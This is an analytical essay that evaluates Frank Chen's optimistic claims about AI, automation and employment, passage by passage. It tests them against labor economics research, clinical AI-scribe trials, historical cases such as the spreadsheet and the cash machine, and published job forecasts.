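# Frank Chen on AI, automation and jobs

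## Frank Chen and his talks on AI and work

Frank Chen is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Between 2016 and 2020 he gave talks and interviews about artificial intelligence, and in several of them he addressed the old worry that machines will put people out of work. He was hopeful. He expected AI to take over routine and dangerous tasks, leaving people with work that calls for more imagination and sympathy. He gave the fullest version of this view in *Humanity + AI* (Chen, 2019), an essay that grew out of a November 2018 talk.

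Chen makes three independent claims. He expected machines to take over the dull parts of a job and leave the rest to the worker. He also expected new jobs to appear as old ones disappeared, and he thought compassion and creativity would keep their value longest.

### From Netscape to a16z

Chen earned a degree in symbolic systems at Stanford when, according to his a16z biography, AI was "going through a deep winter". He then worked at IBM Research, Apple, Oracle and GO before joining Netscape, the early web browser company that Marc Andreessen co-founded. There he was director of product management, and his team made directory and security software, according to *a16z Partner Frank Chen on The Future of Car Ownership* (2019), the notes for an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC. He later joined Loudcloud, which ran computer systems for other companies. *Frank Chen*, a profile in Worth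 magazine, lists Ford and Blockbuster among the customers whose systems his teams set up.

Loudcloud became Opsware, a software company, and Chen ran its products. Its chief executive, Ben Horowitz, sold it to Hewlett-Packard in 2007 for $1.6 billion, according to a16z's *Ben Horowitz*. Chen moved to HP, and when Andreessen and Horowitz started their own investment firm, he joined them. Deciphr's *20VC a16z Partner Frank Chen on The Future of Car Ownership*, a machine-made summary of the podcast, quotes him as saying in 2019 that he had got into venture capital "by accident".

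At a16z he built the team that researched new technologies and evaluated startups. He told Software Engineering Daily (2018), a podcast for programmers, that entrepreneurs came asking for money and he got to ask them what they needed it for. His job was to help work out which of them were worth investing in. He also became the firm's explainer, and wrote a primer on AI for general readers. When a16z posted *10 Years Too Early* (Chen, 2018), a talk about his career, it billed him as its "lead trend watcher". He now runs the firm's programs for founders of young companies.

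Chen came to the subject of work as a product manager and investor. He had a close view of what startups were building and hoped to sell, and he had read a good deal. He is not a labor economist and did no studies of employment himself.

### Tasks, jobs and the machine learning of 2018

When a doctor examines a patient, explains what is wrong and types up the record, each of these activities is a task. The doctor's job is the whole bundle of tasks that one worker is paid to do, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. In *16 Minutes on the News #37* (Chen and Chokshi, 2020), Chen described a job as an "ever-changing bundle of tasks" and credited the idea largely to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

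Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, as when software listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and writes the record by itself. Augmentation means that the person still does the task but does it better or faster, as when software marks a suspicious patch on a scan and the doctor decides what it means. Displacement happens when a doctor loses her job because the clinic finds it can see the same number of patients with fewer doctors.

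Automation need not displace workers, since a doctor may spend the time it saves on her patients, but augmentation can, because a doctor who works twice as fast can do the work of two. People who use "augmentation" to reassure others tend to skip this. The word was in use at a16z before Chen took up the subject. In *Automation, Jobs, & the Future of Work (and Income)*, Davenport, Kirby and Chokshi (2016) discussed how machines had moved from dangerous work to dull work and then to decisions. The two guests argued that the key to coping was telling automation and augmentation apart.

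Nearly all the AI in Chen's talks is machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Chen described systems that by 2018 could transcribe phone calls and flag angry customers, check callers for fraud using nearly 1,400 features of the sound, and color in the parts of a tissue sample most likely to be cancerous. Simultaneous translation was improving. Self-driving cars were in road trials but not yet safe enough to replace human drivers.

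AI systems at the time typically did one thing. To get high accuracy on a language task, developers had to design a model for that task and train it on a great deal of data, as Chen and Chokshi explained when a more general model arrived in 2020. Much of the data also needed human labels. In *When Humanity Meets A.I* (Chokshi, Chen and Li, 2016), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, gave the example of a household robot whose owners would want to teach it a chore by demonstrating and explaining it, which deep learning, the most successful branch of machine learning, could not yet handle. She said reasoning, abstraction and understanding people's intentions were still largely unsolved. Chen's list of things that machines were "currently not good at", which included empathy and creativity, dates from this period. His advice about work therefore depends on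 limits that he described only as current.

### What he said, and what his guests said

Chen was sometimes the expert in these conversations and sometimes the host, so it is easy to credit him with other people's views. In the June 2016 interview with Li, which hardly touches on employment, he mostly asked questions. The closest he came to the subject was a remark about driver assistance in cars, which he placed on a continuum between "intelligence augmentation" and full autonomy. He wondered how a driver somewhere in the middle would know when to take over again. Li argued that the people who build AI need more "humanistic thinking", and Chen's later calls for empathic design are in much the same spirit.

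In June 2017, Chen asked what people in firms would do once algorithms made better decisions than biased humans. He raised the question in *Companies, Networks, Crowds* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2017), a discussion of a new book by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both of MIT. Brynjolfsson replied that machines were very good at a "tiny sliver" of human decision-making, and that somebody still had to define the problem. McAfee said that people and machines fail in different ways, so it is useful to combine them. Chen agreed and predicted that people would one day be "horrified" to find a doctor or lawyer working without an AI companion.

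In the episode's darkest remark, Brynjolfsson said that technology makes the pie bigger but no economic law guarantees everyone a share, and that more and more people had lost out over the previous ten or twenty years. Chen did not pursue the point. His essay also does not discuss how workers and owners would divide the gains from AI, which is a large omission from a case for optimism about work.

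In May 2018, Software Engineering Daily interviewed Chen as an expert on self-driving cars. He cited analysts who expected a ride in a self-driving fleet to cost about 50 cents a mile within ten years, compared with 80 cents for running one's own car. Cities would be able to reuse the land taken up by parking lots (14% of Los Angeles, by his figure), so he recommended urban design as a career. He also looked forward to robots that harvest strawberries. The interview did not cover what the drivers and strawberry pickers would do instead, although the rides would be cheaper partly because no driver has to be paid. In his 2019 interview, according to Deciphr's summary, he said the driver was a significant part of the cost of a ride-hailing trip. He was more careful about timing. He had noticed that the longer people had worked on self-driving software, the more pessimistic they were, and his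 own estimate was five to fifteen years.

On November 5, 2018, a16z released *Automation + Work, Human + Machine* (Akella and Daugherty, 2018), a conversation between Chen and two guests about how factory work had changed since Henry Ford and which skills people would need in future. Both guests had a commercial interest in the subject. Prasad Akella ran Drishti, a startup that films assembly workers and suggests corrections to them. Paul Daugherty was chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture and had just published a book on work in the age of AI. Chen's essay also cites Drishti's results and quotes Daugherty as saying that no earlier trend had moved through his company as fast as AI.

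Chen gave his own talk that same month at the a16z Summit, the firm's annual event. It was billed as an account of how AI would "augment, enhance, create, and yes, replace humans". That wording is blunter than most of what Chen said himself. The essay followed on February 22, 2019.

The 20VC episode came out two days later. The host, Harry Stebbings, asked what automation would do to the labor market and to class distinctions, and Chen went further than he had in the essay. Deciphr quotes him as saying that more white-collar jobs were created after the spreadsheet than in the decades before it, and that there are dangerous jobs nobody wants to do. In Deciphr's summary, he also says that AI will change the nature of work without eliminating jobs, but that sentence is the software's paraphrase. The software also misspells Daugherty's name, so its wording may not be exact.

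In the last item, from July 2020, Sonal Chokshi, the host of a16z's podcast, asked Chen about GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI. She mentioned speculation that customer support agents and legal assistants were at risk, and he answered that such models would create new tasks as well as automate old ones.

A search found no later comments by Chen on jobs. His a16z biography lists later news episodes, on subjects such as an AI image generator and the semiconductor shortage, but none has employment in its title. His last known public comments on work therefore came more than two years before ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to a mass audience.

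### The plan of the 2019 essay

The essay opens with two kinds of frightening headline. In one, robots take people's jobs; Chen's example is a McKinsey forecast that he reads as putting a third of workers out of a job by 2030. In the other, AI surpasses its makers and humanity becomes the lesser species. Chen answers both with a "counter-narrative" drawn from the back pages of the newspapers. He writes that with careful and empathic design, people can live longer and safer lives, do more creative work and understand each other better. He claims only that this is possible if people build AI well, which is much weaker than predicting that they will.

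After a few pages on how fast the field was growing, he sorts his examples into five kinds of benefit:

1. Automating routine work leaves people more time to be creative. Software from the startup People.ai, for instance, fills in customer records that salespeople used to type.
2. Machine learning gives people "superpowers in the physical world", such as a daily laser scan of a building site that shows where the work has strayed from the plans.
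3. It helps people make better decisions. One product warns employers when the wording of a job advertisement is likely to skew the applicants towards men.
4. It takes over dangerous work. Drones in Rwanda deliver blood to remote places.
5. It helps people understand each other. A crisis line that works by text message learned that the word "ibuprofen" was 14 times more predictive of suicide than the word "suicide".

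Only the first and the fourth are mainly about machines taking over work. The second and third mostly describe tools for people who keep their jobs, and the fifth has little to do with employment beyond the work of counselors and translators. Chen's argument about jobs is scattered through what is otherwise a list of promising products.

He then promises three suggestions for getting to a good future. The first is to train systems on inclusive, high-quality data, and the second is to avoid turning AI into an arms race between countries and to keep sharing code and data. Instead of a clear third suggestion, he gives a short passage that begins "Finally, a word on jobs", in which he says that predicting the future of employment is "beyond the scope of this presentation". He notes that more recent studies, by the research firm Gartner among others, forecast new jobs where earlier ones had forecast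 mass unemployment. He then uses a chart from the investor Kai-Fu Lee to show which kinds of work machines would take over first, and closes with some thoughts on what to teach children.

The disclaimer is fair, and it limits what anyone can hold Chen to. He gave no figure for jobs lost or gained, and no date. But his essay opens by opposing forecasts of mass unemployment and ends by pointing to a more cheerful forecast, which leaves readers with a definite impression of where employment is going. The only evidence he gives for that impression is one sentence about other people's studies.

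### The firm's stake in the examples

Chen had a financial interest in much of what he described, and he was open about it. The essay identifies nine companies that a16z had funded: People.ai, the legal software company Everlaw, the lender Branch, the drone makers Zipline and Shield.ai, and four companies working on self-driving vehicles (DeepMap, Applied Intuition, Voyage and Cyngn). Branch was his most recent investment, according to 20VC. In a 2017 appearance, he also mentioned that a16z was an investor in Lyft, one of the companies he later expected to run self-driving fleets.

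An investor's examples can all be accurate and still be a skewed sample. Chen heard pitches as part of his job, and startups that sell software to employers have good reason to present it as a help to staff. Their pitches are unlikely to include the experiences of workers whose employers turned out to need fewer of them. According to the legal notice under the essay, some of the essay's information comes from companies a16z has funded, and the firm "has not independently verified" it.

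Chen reports that factories using Drishti raised labor productivity by 25%, that sales teams using a tool called Cresta.ai raised their conversion rates by 20%, and that builders on a Kaiser Permanente medical office became 38% more productive with the help of those laser scans. He says how many people the employer hired only in the case of Amazon's warehouses. The other figures measure output per worker, which can rise whether employment goes up or down. For example, a construction firm whose crews get 38% more done can put up more buildings with the same number of people, or the same number of buildings with about 28% fewer people.

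## Automating tasks within a job

Chen's first claim is that when software takes over the routine part of a job, the worker spends the time saved on something more creative or more personal. His best example is Suki, a startup whose software listens to a doctor talking with a patient and updates the medical record, so that the doctor can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. People.ai's software does something similar for salespeople. Chen adds that it makes their customer records more complete, and a salesperson might learn from them to call a certain customer on a Friday afternoon. He expects salespeople to spend the time they save understanding their customers' problems.

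Chen's legal example, Everlaw, fits the pattern less well. Before a trial, someone must search terabytes of emails, pictures and other files for the ones that matter. Everlaw's software sorts and tags them, and Chen writes that lawyers can then concentrate on building a story that a jury can follow, which is more creative work. But he also says that paralegals spent "hundreds or thousands of hours" on the search, and he does not say what they would do instead.

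Chen makes his strongest prediction about doctors. He believes that once software for record-keeping and diagnosis reaches most clinics, patients will choose their doctors "largely based on who has the best bedside manner". He had heard a similar view on the 2017 podcast with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, where McAfee said that he wanted his doctor to empathize with him and persuade him to follow the treatment, and that an AI would soon be the expert on diagnosis. Other a16z guests were warier of dividing the work so neatly. According to the firm's summary of the 2016 episode with Davenport and colleagues, the argument "isn't as simple as" giving people the creative and emotional work and machines the rest.

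Chen writes as if workers keep whatever time the software saves them. In most workplaces the employer has a say in whether they do, and the number of jobs depends on what the employer decides.

### A 35-minute visit

Chen had seen the problem for himself. At his last checkup, his doctor spent about 35 minutes with him, and for about 25 of them the doctor was busy with a laptop. That left ten minutes for Chen. A simple formula gives the number of doctors that a clinic needs:

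doctors needed = visits × minutes per visit ÷ minutes each doctor has

Take a clinic with 6,000 visits a week, where each doctor has 2,100 minutes (35 hours) a week for patients. If every visit lasts 35 minutes, the clinic needs 100 doctors. Now suppose software does all the laptop work, which is the most it could do.

| What the clinic does | Visits per week | Minutes per visit | Doctors needed |
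|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 6,000 | 35 | 100 |
| Gives all the saved time to patients | 6,000 | 35 | 100 |
| Doubles the doctor's attention | 6,000 | 20 | 57 |
| Leaves attention as it was | 6,000 | 10 | 29 |
| Doubles both attention and visits | 12,000 | 20 | 114 |

Chen's hopes come closest to the second row, where patients get three and a half times as much attention and every doctor keeps a job. But the clinic pays for the software and sees no more patients than before. If the clinic only doubles the attention each patient gets, patients are still much better off, but it can manage with 57% of its current number of doctors. If the number of visits also doubles, it needs 114% of its current number.

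The software saves 25 minutes a visit in all four cases, so the time saved does not alone determine how many doctors have work. To keep all 100, the clinic has to increase attention per visit, the number of visits, or both, by a combined factor of 3.5. Whether it does depends on how many more visits people want and who pays for longer ones. Chen gives no evidence on either point, for doctors or for workers in other jobs.

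### Rating occupations and rating tasks

People who forecast automation for a whole economy face the same gap between tasks and jobs. In the best-known pessimistic estimate, *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They began with 70 occupations whose prospects seemed clear and, with the help of machine learning researchers, marked each one as automatable or not. They then described these occupations by nine characteristics from a US government database, such as how much manual dexterity, originality, persuasion or care for others the work requires. They used these examples to train a statistical model that gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they counted anything above 70% as high risk.

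The 47% is therefore the share of workers in occupations that machines could probably take over at some point, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, although many people have quoted the number as if they had.

"The Future of Employment" agrees with Chen that machines are bad at creative and social work, and its model gives occupations that require these skills a lower probability of automation. It puts the probability at 3.5% for lawyers and 94% for paralegals. These figures suggest that Everlaw's software will help lawyers, whom Chen mentions, but hurt paralegals, whom he leaves out.

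A single score for an occupation doesn't reflect how differently people in it spend their days. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn tried to correct for this in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), using a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks did their work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues estimated how the earlier scores varied with the tasks people reported, then used this to calculate a new score for each worker. About 9% of workers had a probability of automation above 70%, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

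Chen names neither study in his essay, and the alarming forecast he quotes is McKinsey's. His later description of a job as a changing bundle of tasks fits the view of Arntz and her colleagues. But their 9% is less comforting than it looks, because it still relies on Frey and Osborne's original scores and counts only the workers whose jobs machines could take over almost entirely. The clinic that doubles its doctors' attention no longer needs 43 of its 100 doctors, even though software has not taken over any doctor's job.

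### People and algorithms together

Chen also argued that people remain useful in the tasks that software is learning. He wrote that studies of cancer diagnosis had shown that people and algorithms together did better than either alone. He compared the software to a spell checker, which catches most typos but is overruled by the writer when it is wrong. If this is right, an employer who wants the best diagnoses has to keep the pathologist. The argument fits poorly with his prediction, in the same essay, that machines will do most of the diagnosing.

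Chen relied on two studies. In the first, *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), Wang, Khosla and colleagues from Harvard Medical School and MIT trained a neural network to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The network learned to tell tumor from normal tissue using millions of small patches from 270 microscope slides, and the researchers turned its output into a heat map of each slide. They tested it on 130 new slides and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a slide with cancer gets a higher score than a slide without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect result is 1. The network reached 0.925, a pathologist reached 0.966, and the two together reached 0.995.

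But the study had only one pathologist, who never used the software. The researchers combined the pathologist's predictions with the network's afterwards, and the result was better because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Chen's spell checker comparison fits his second source better, a Google study from October 2018. Steiner and colleagues had six pathologists read 70 slides with and without an algorithm's help, according to the review article *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role*. With help, the pathologists detected 91% of the very small tumors, compared with 83% without it, and they worked faster. With help, they were also more accurate than the algorithm alone.

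By the time Chen gave his talk in November 2018, the older of his two studies was out of date, because software had already overtaken the pathologist of 2016. Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, reported an AUC above 0.97 on the same test slides. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists an entry from Harvard and MIT at 0.994, almost exactly what the pathologist and the network had achieved together two years earlier. A pathologist might still have improved the newer system's score, but not by much.

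The same thing happens in other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit that makes different tests comparable) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. So adding a person did not usually improve the AI's results.

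The results depended largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one group of experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. Chen's rule therefore holds for tasks that people still do better than AI, and there are fewer of these as AI improves.

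In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The cases included the patient's history and test results, so neither the doctors nor GPT-4 had to gather that information from a patient.

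Newer systems have produced similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, this time by 0.35. The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

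However, they also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which helps Chen's case. This is only a correlation, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, in most of the older experiments, the AI and the person both judged the whole case, and the person made the final decision. Chen's first claim is instead about splitting the work, with the software writing the record while the doctor does the rest.

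### AI note-taking in clinics

Researchers have now tested that split in randomized trials, though not with Suki. Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI note-takers, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual methods. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that over two months, Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note with Nabla fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. Doctors in the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the software accounts for about 23 of the 41 seconds saved. The doctors used it in only about 30% of their visits, which must have lowered the average saving.

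*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a bigger effect at the University of Wisconsin. The trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a product called Abridge in one of three waves. They used it for a much larger share of their notes, typically about 71%. With a few extreme readings excluded, Abridge saved them about 20 minutes in an eight-hour day.

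A much larger but non-randomized study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues came out in April 2026. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* compared 1,809 clinicians who had access to an AI note-taker with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. Those with access spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. Clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to take part, so those who volunteered may have been the ones with the most to gain.

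Chen's anecdote is consistent with a saving of up to 25 minutes a visit, but the trials found a saving of about 20 minutes a day at most. Saving 16 minutes in eight hours is about 3%, so the clinic with 100 doctors could employ three fewer if it used all the saved time to reduce staffing.

Part of the reason is that writing notes is only one of the things doctors do on a computer. Before they adopted the software, the clinicians studied by Rotenstein and colleagues spent 7.4 hours in the records system for every eight hours of scheduled patients, including 2.7 hours on documentation. If Chen's doctor divided his time the same way, he spent about nine of the 25 minutes writing. Doctors also have to check what the software writes. Doctors in the UCLA trial said its notes "occasionally" contained errors that mattered clinically, most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

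The time saved on paperwork looks much larger in simulated visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, paperwork took up 36.3% of a simulated visit without the software and 11.2% with it, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

Some evidence supports Chen on where the time goes. At nine sites of Britain's National Health Service, doctors using an AI note-taker spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients during appointments, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows 'transformative' patient benefits*. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin found their clinicians more attentive. Doctors in the UCLA trial had somewhat better burnout scores, which may matter more to them than saving 23 seconds a note.

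Clinicians also use some of the time saved to see more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that the software added about half a visit per clinician per week, or 1.7%. Adopters' average fell from 28.2 visits a week to 26.8, but it fell further among clinicians who did not adopt the software. The extra half-visit a week brings in about $167 a month in fees per clinician, which gives a hospital a modest reason to ask for more visits instead of longer ones.

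None of these studies reports that a doctor lost work. At the Wisconsin health system, the jobs most at risk were those of the human scribes who listen to visits remotely and type up the notes. Scribes do little else, whereas note-writing is only one of a doctor's many tasks. As the software spread beyond the trial, the number of clinicians using these scribes fell from 250 to 35, according to Afshar and Baumann, and the health system's spending on scribes fell by $4.4 million.

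## Earlier automation and the creation of new jobs

Chen's second claim is that new technology creates more work than it removes, so people like the Wisconsin scribes will have other jobs to go to. He makes it most fully in *The Investor as a Servant Leader with Frank Chen of Andreessen Horowitz*, an interview from around 2020 on Faith Driven Entrepreneur, a podcast for Christian business owners. He says people can easily see which jobs a machine will end but struggle to see which ones will follow. Anyone who saw a Model T could tell that saddle makers were in trouble, but nobody could have guessed that Walmart would become the largest private employer in the United States. Chen draws "a direct line" from the car to the suburb and from the suburb to the big-box store.

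He also lists occupations that he thinks did not exist 10, 20 or 30 years earlier, among them wind turbine technician, data scientist and drone pilot. Another of his examples, genetic counselor, is older than that, since Sarah Lawrence College in New York opened a program for them in 1969. The list also includes Lyft drivers, whom Chen expected self-driving fleets to replace.

This is a good answer to people who count only the jobs at risk. Their figure leaves out the new jobs, which nobody can name yet. But if nobody could foresee Walmart, we also can't be sure that anything as large will follow AI. Chen therefore has to rely on history, and his case depends largely on how well he interprets it.

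### The spreadsheet and the cash machine

Chen's main historical example is the spreadsheet. Deciphr quotes him as saying that white-collar jobs grew after its introduction. VisiCalc, the first modern spreadsheet program, went on sale in October 1979. According to a radio report carried by WUWM (2015), it could do in seconds what used to take a person a whole day.

The job figures for accounting seem at first to support Chen. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites a count by the podcast Planet Money, which found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 but 600,000 more accountants, a net gain of 200,000 jobs. The WUWM report explains how this could happen. Once calculations took little effort, clients began asking their accountants what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less. Similarly, the clinic in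 the earlier example can keep all its doctors if patients want enough extra visits.

Chen's colleague David George (2026) gives larger numbers in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, estimating a loss of about a million bookkeepers and a gain of about 1.5 million financial analysts. Just before this, he writes that the spreadsheet led to "an explosion of bookkeepers", which his figures contradict.

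Both counts show clerical work shrinking and analytical work growing, but neither tracks individual workers. Some employers hire bookkeeping clerks with only a high school diploma, while accountants usually need a degree, so many clerks could not simply move into accounting. Bookkeeping clerk jobs are still declining, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 6% fall between 2024 and 2034.

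George's argument about travel agents has the same problem. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, and he argues that those who left found other work because the national employment rate, adjusted for aging, has hardly changed. That rate could stay the same even if many former agents had retired early or taken worse jobs. His evidence is stronger for those who stayed, since average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the overall average to 99%.

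Job growth that follows an invention may also have other causes. According to census figures, the United States had 39,000 accountants and auditors in 1910 and 1.8 million in 2000, a rise from 0.1% to 1.4% of all workers. Companies had grown larger, tax law had become more complicated, and governments wanted more financial disclosure. These changes would have created work for accountants even without VisiCalc. Bookkeepers' share of employment was already falling in the 1970s.

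The same problem affects Chen's broader claim about white-collar work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, office work's share of employment rose from 1870 to 1970, a rise that ended before the spreadsheet arrived. Management's share rose quickly between 1970 and 2005, but that rise also began before VisiCalc. Chen may well be right about the raw number of jobs, since a bigger workforce has more jobs of most kinds. To credit the spreadsheet, he would need to estimate how many jobs there would have been without it, perhaps by comparing firms that adopted it early with similar firms that adopted it late.

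More recently, the number of accountants has fallen as well. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. The gain Planet Money counted was therefore not permanent. But employers were complaining of a shortage, so this is not a simple case of software putting accountants out of work.

Chen tells a similar story about cash machines. Banks needed fewer tellers in each branch, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks competed by opening more of them. The total number of tellers grew until, in his words, "very recently". He leaves out that American lawmakers were also lifting restrictions on where banks could open branches. Although the number of tellers rose, their share of all employment fell after 1980.

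### Amazon's warehouses

In a more modern example, Chen writes that Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of Kiva robots to carry bins around its warehouses while also hiring hundreds of thousands of people. One of those hired, Nissa Scott, told the New York Times that looking after the robots was the most mentally challenging job in the building.

He was right that both numbers were rising, and they kept rising after his talk. Amazon reported 566,000 employees at the end of 2017 and about 1.6 million at the end of 2021. These totals include office and shop staff, but most of the growth was in warehouses and delivery. It happened mainly because customers were ordering far more, especially during the pandemic. Robots probably contributed by making each order cheaper to fill, though the totals don't measure how much they helped.

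Since then, Amazon's robots have kept increasing in number while its workforce has stopped growing. The company had about 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024, slightly fewer than three years before, and it announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Karen Weise reported in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots* (New York Times, 2025) that, according to internal documents, Amazon hoped to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 while avoiding over 600,000 hires they would otherwise need to make. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

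Under such a plan, Amazon does not have to dismiss any warehouse workers. It loses many workers each year and can shrink its workforce by replacing fewer of them, so this mostly affects applicants who never get an offer. The company did dismiss office staff, announcing about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but he attributed the first round of cuts to company culture.

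Scott's experience may not be typical of automated warehouses either. The BBC describes the Jennifer Unit, an earpiece that tells warehouse workers which products to collect, one tiny step at a time. The earpiece removes the last slightly interesting part of the job, whereas the spreadsheet removed the most boring part of accounting.

### Truck drivers

Chen argues for automating long-haul trucking on safety grounds. He writes that more people die in this occupation than in any other, and that truckers are more than twice as likely as other people to be obese. He wants them "out of their cabs" as soon as software can drive more safely than they do.

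Chen's figure is a count of deaths, which is high partly because there are so many drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 987 deaths among truck and delivery drivers in 2017, the most in any occupation. That was about 27 deaths for every 100,000 full-time workers, compared with about 100 in fishing, 84 in logging and 3.5 across all jobs. The essay's wording is therefore correct, but Chen was wrong by the usual measure, the death rate, when he told Faith Driven Entrepreneur that trucking was "the most dangerous job". His concern is still reasonable, since a driver was nearly eight times as likely to die at work as the average worker.

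Chen did not explain in either place what the drivers would do next. In the podcast he mentioned a "huge truck driver shortage", which suggests that self-driving trucks would fill jobs nobody wants. Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco questioned this idea in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2019). They found that the market for drivers worked much like the market for other manual workers, so higher pay should attract more drivers. Even a real shortage would protect the roughly two million Americans who drive heavy trucks only until self-driving trucks had filled the vacancies.

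A driverless-industry opinion piece in Fortune (2023) lists jobs that driverless trucks create, including remote assistance specialists, vehicle technicians and mapping experts, and names colleges that train people for them. The list gives little indication of how many people will hold these jobs. Much of the saving from a driverless truck comes from not paying a driver, and that saving would disappear if each truck needed as much paid help as before. The truck can also run while a driver would be asleep. The industry could therefore save money and still create some jobs, but it is unlikely to create one for every driver it replaces.

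Automation has displaced few truck drivers so far. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the software kept driving. In early 2026 the company aimed to have a few hundred driverless trucks by the end of the year. Chen's 2018 estimate of five to 15 years for self-driving cars looks sensible for trucks too, but the effect on truckers' employment is still too small to test his optimism.

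### The forecasts Chen compared

Chen's essay cites a pessimistic forecast from McKinsey, which he took to mean that a third of workers would be out of a job by 2030, and an optimistic one from Gartner. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), the source of the first forecast, gives three kinds of estimate, and none of them supports his reading.

The first kind is displaced work. McKinsey's researchers estimated that by 2030 automation could take over work equal to 400 million full-time jobs worldwide, about 15% of the total, or 800 million if employers adopted it very quickly. They also estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people would have to change occupation. This number is smaller because many displaced workers can find similar jobs elsewhere. For the United States, the top of the range was about a third of the workforce, which is probably the source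 of Chen's figure. These workers would need a new occupation, but McKinsey did not predict that they would all be unemployed.

The researchers estimated that rising incomes, aging populations and investment would create 555 million to 890 million jobs. In their central case, the world would have more than enough work if people could move into it quickly.

In December 2017, within weeks of McKinsey's forecast, Gartner predicted that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs and create 2.3 million in 2020. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, published two months before Chen's talk, projected that 75 million jobs would disappear by 2022 and 133 million new ones would emerge.

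| Forecast | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, by 2030 (central case) | 400 million | 555–890 million | +155–490 million |
| Gartner, in 2020 | 1.8 million | 2.3 million | +0.5 million |
| World Economic Forum, by 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |

All three forecasts show a net gain in jobs, so they don't support Chen's contrast between gloomy early studies and hopeful later ones. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate would have been a better example of a gloomy study, although it didn't forecast unemployment. The three net figures also measure different things. McKinsey included jobs unrelated to AI, such as care for the elderly, while Gartner counted only jobs that AI would create or destroy.

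None of this is strong evidence for Chen's hopes. The pandemic eliminated far more jobs in 2020 than Gartner expected AI to create, and no statistical agency counts jobs by whether AI created them, so nobody can say whether Gartner was right. The World Economic Forum surveyed 313 large employers, who expected to cut just under a million jobs and add 1.74 million, and extrapolated from their answers to large firms worldwide. In 2023 the Forum instead predicted a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, but in 2025 it predicted a net gain of 78 million by 2030.

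### When new tasks fall behind

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a way to think about Chen's claim without having to guess at future job titles. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they treat the demand for labor as the result of three main forces:

change in labor demand = productivity gains − displacement + new tasks

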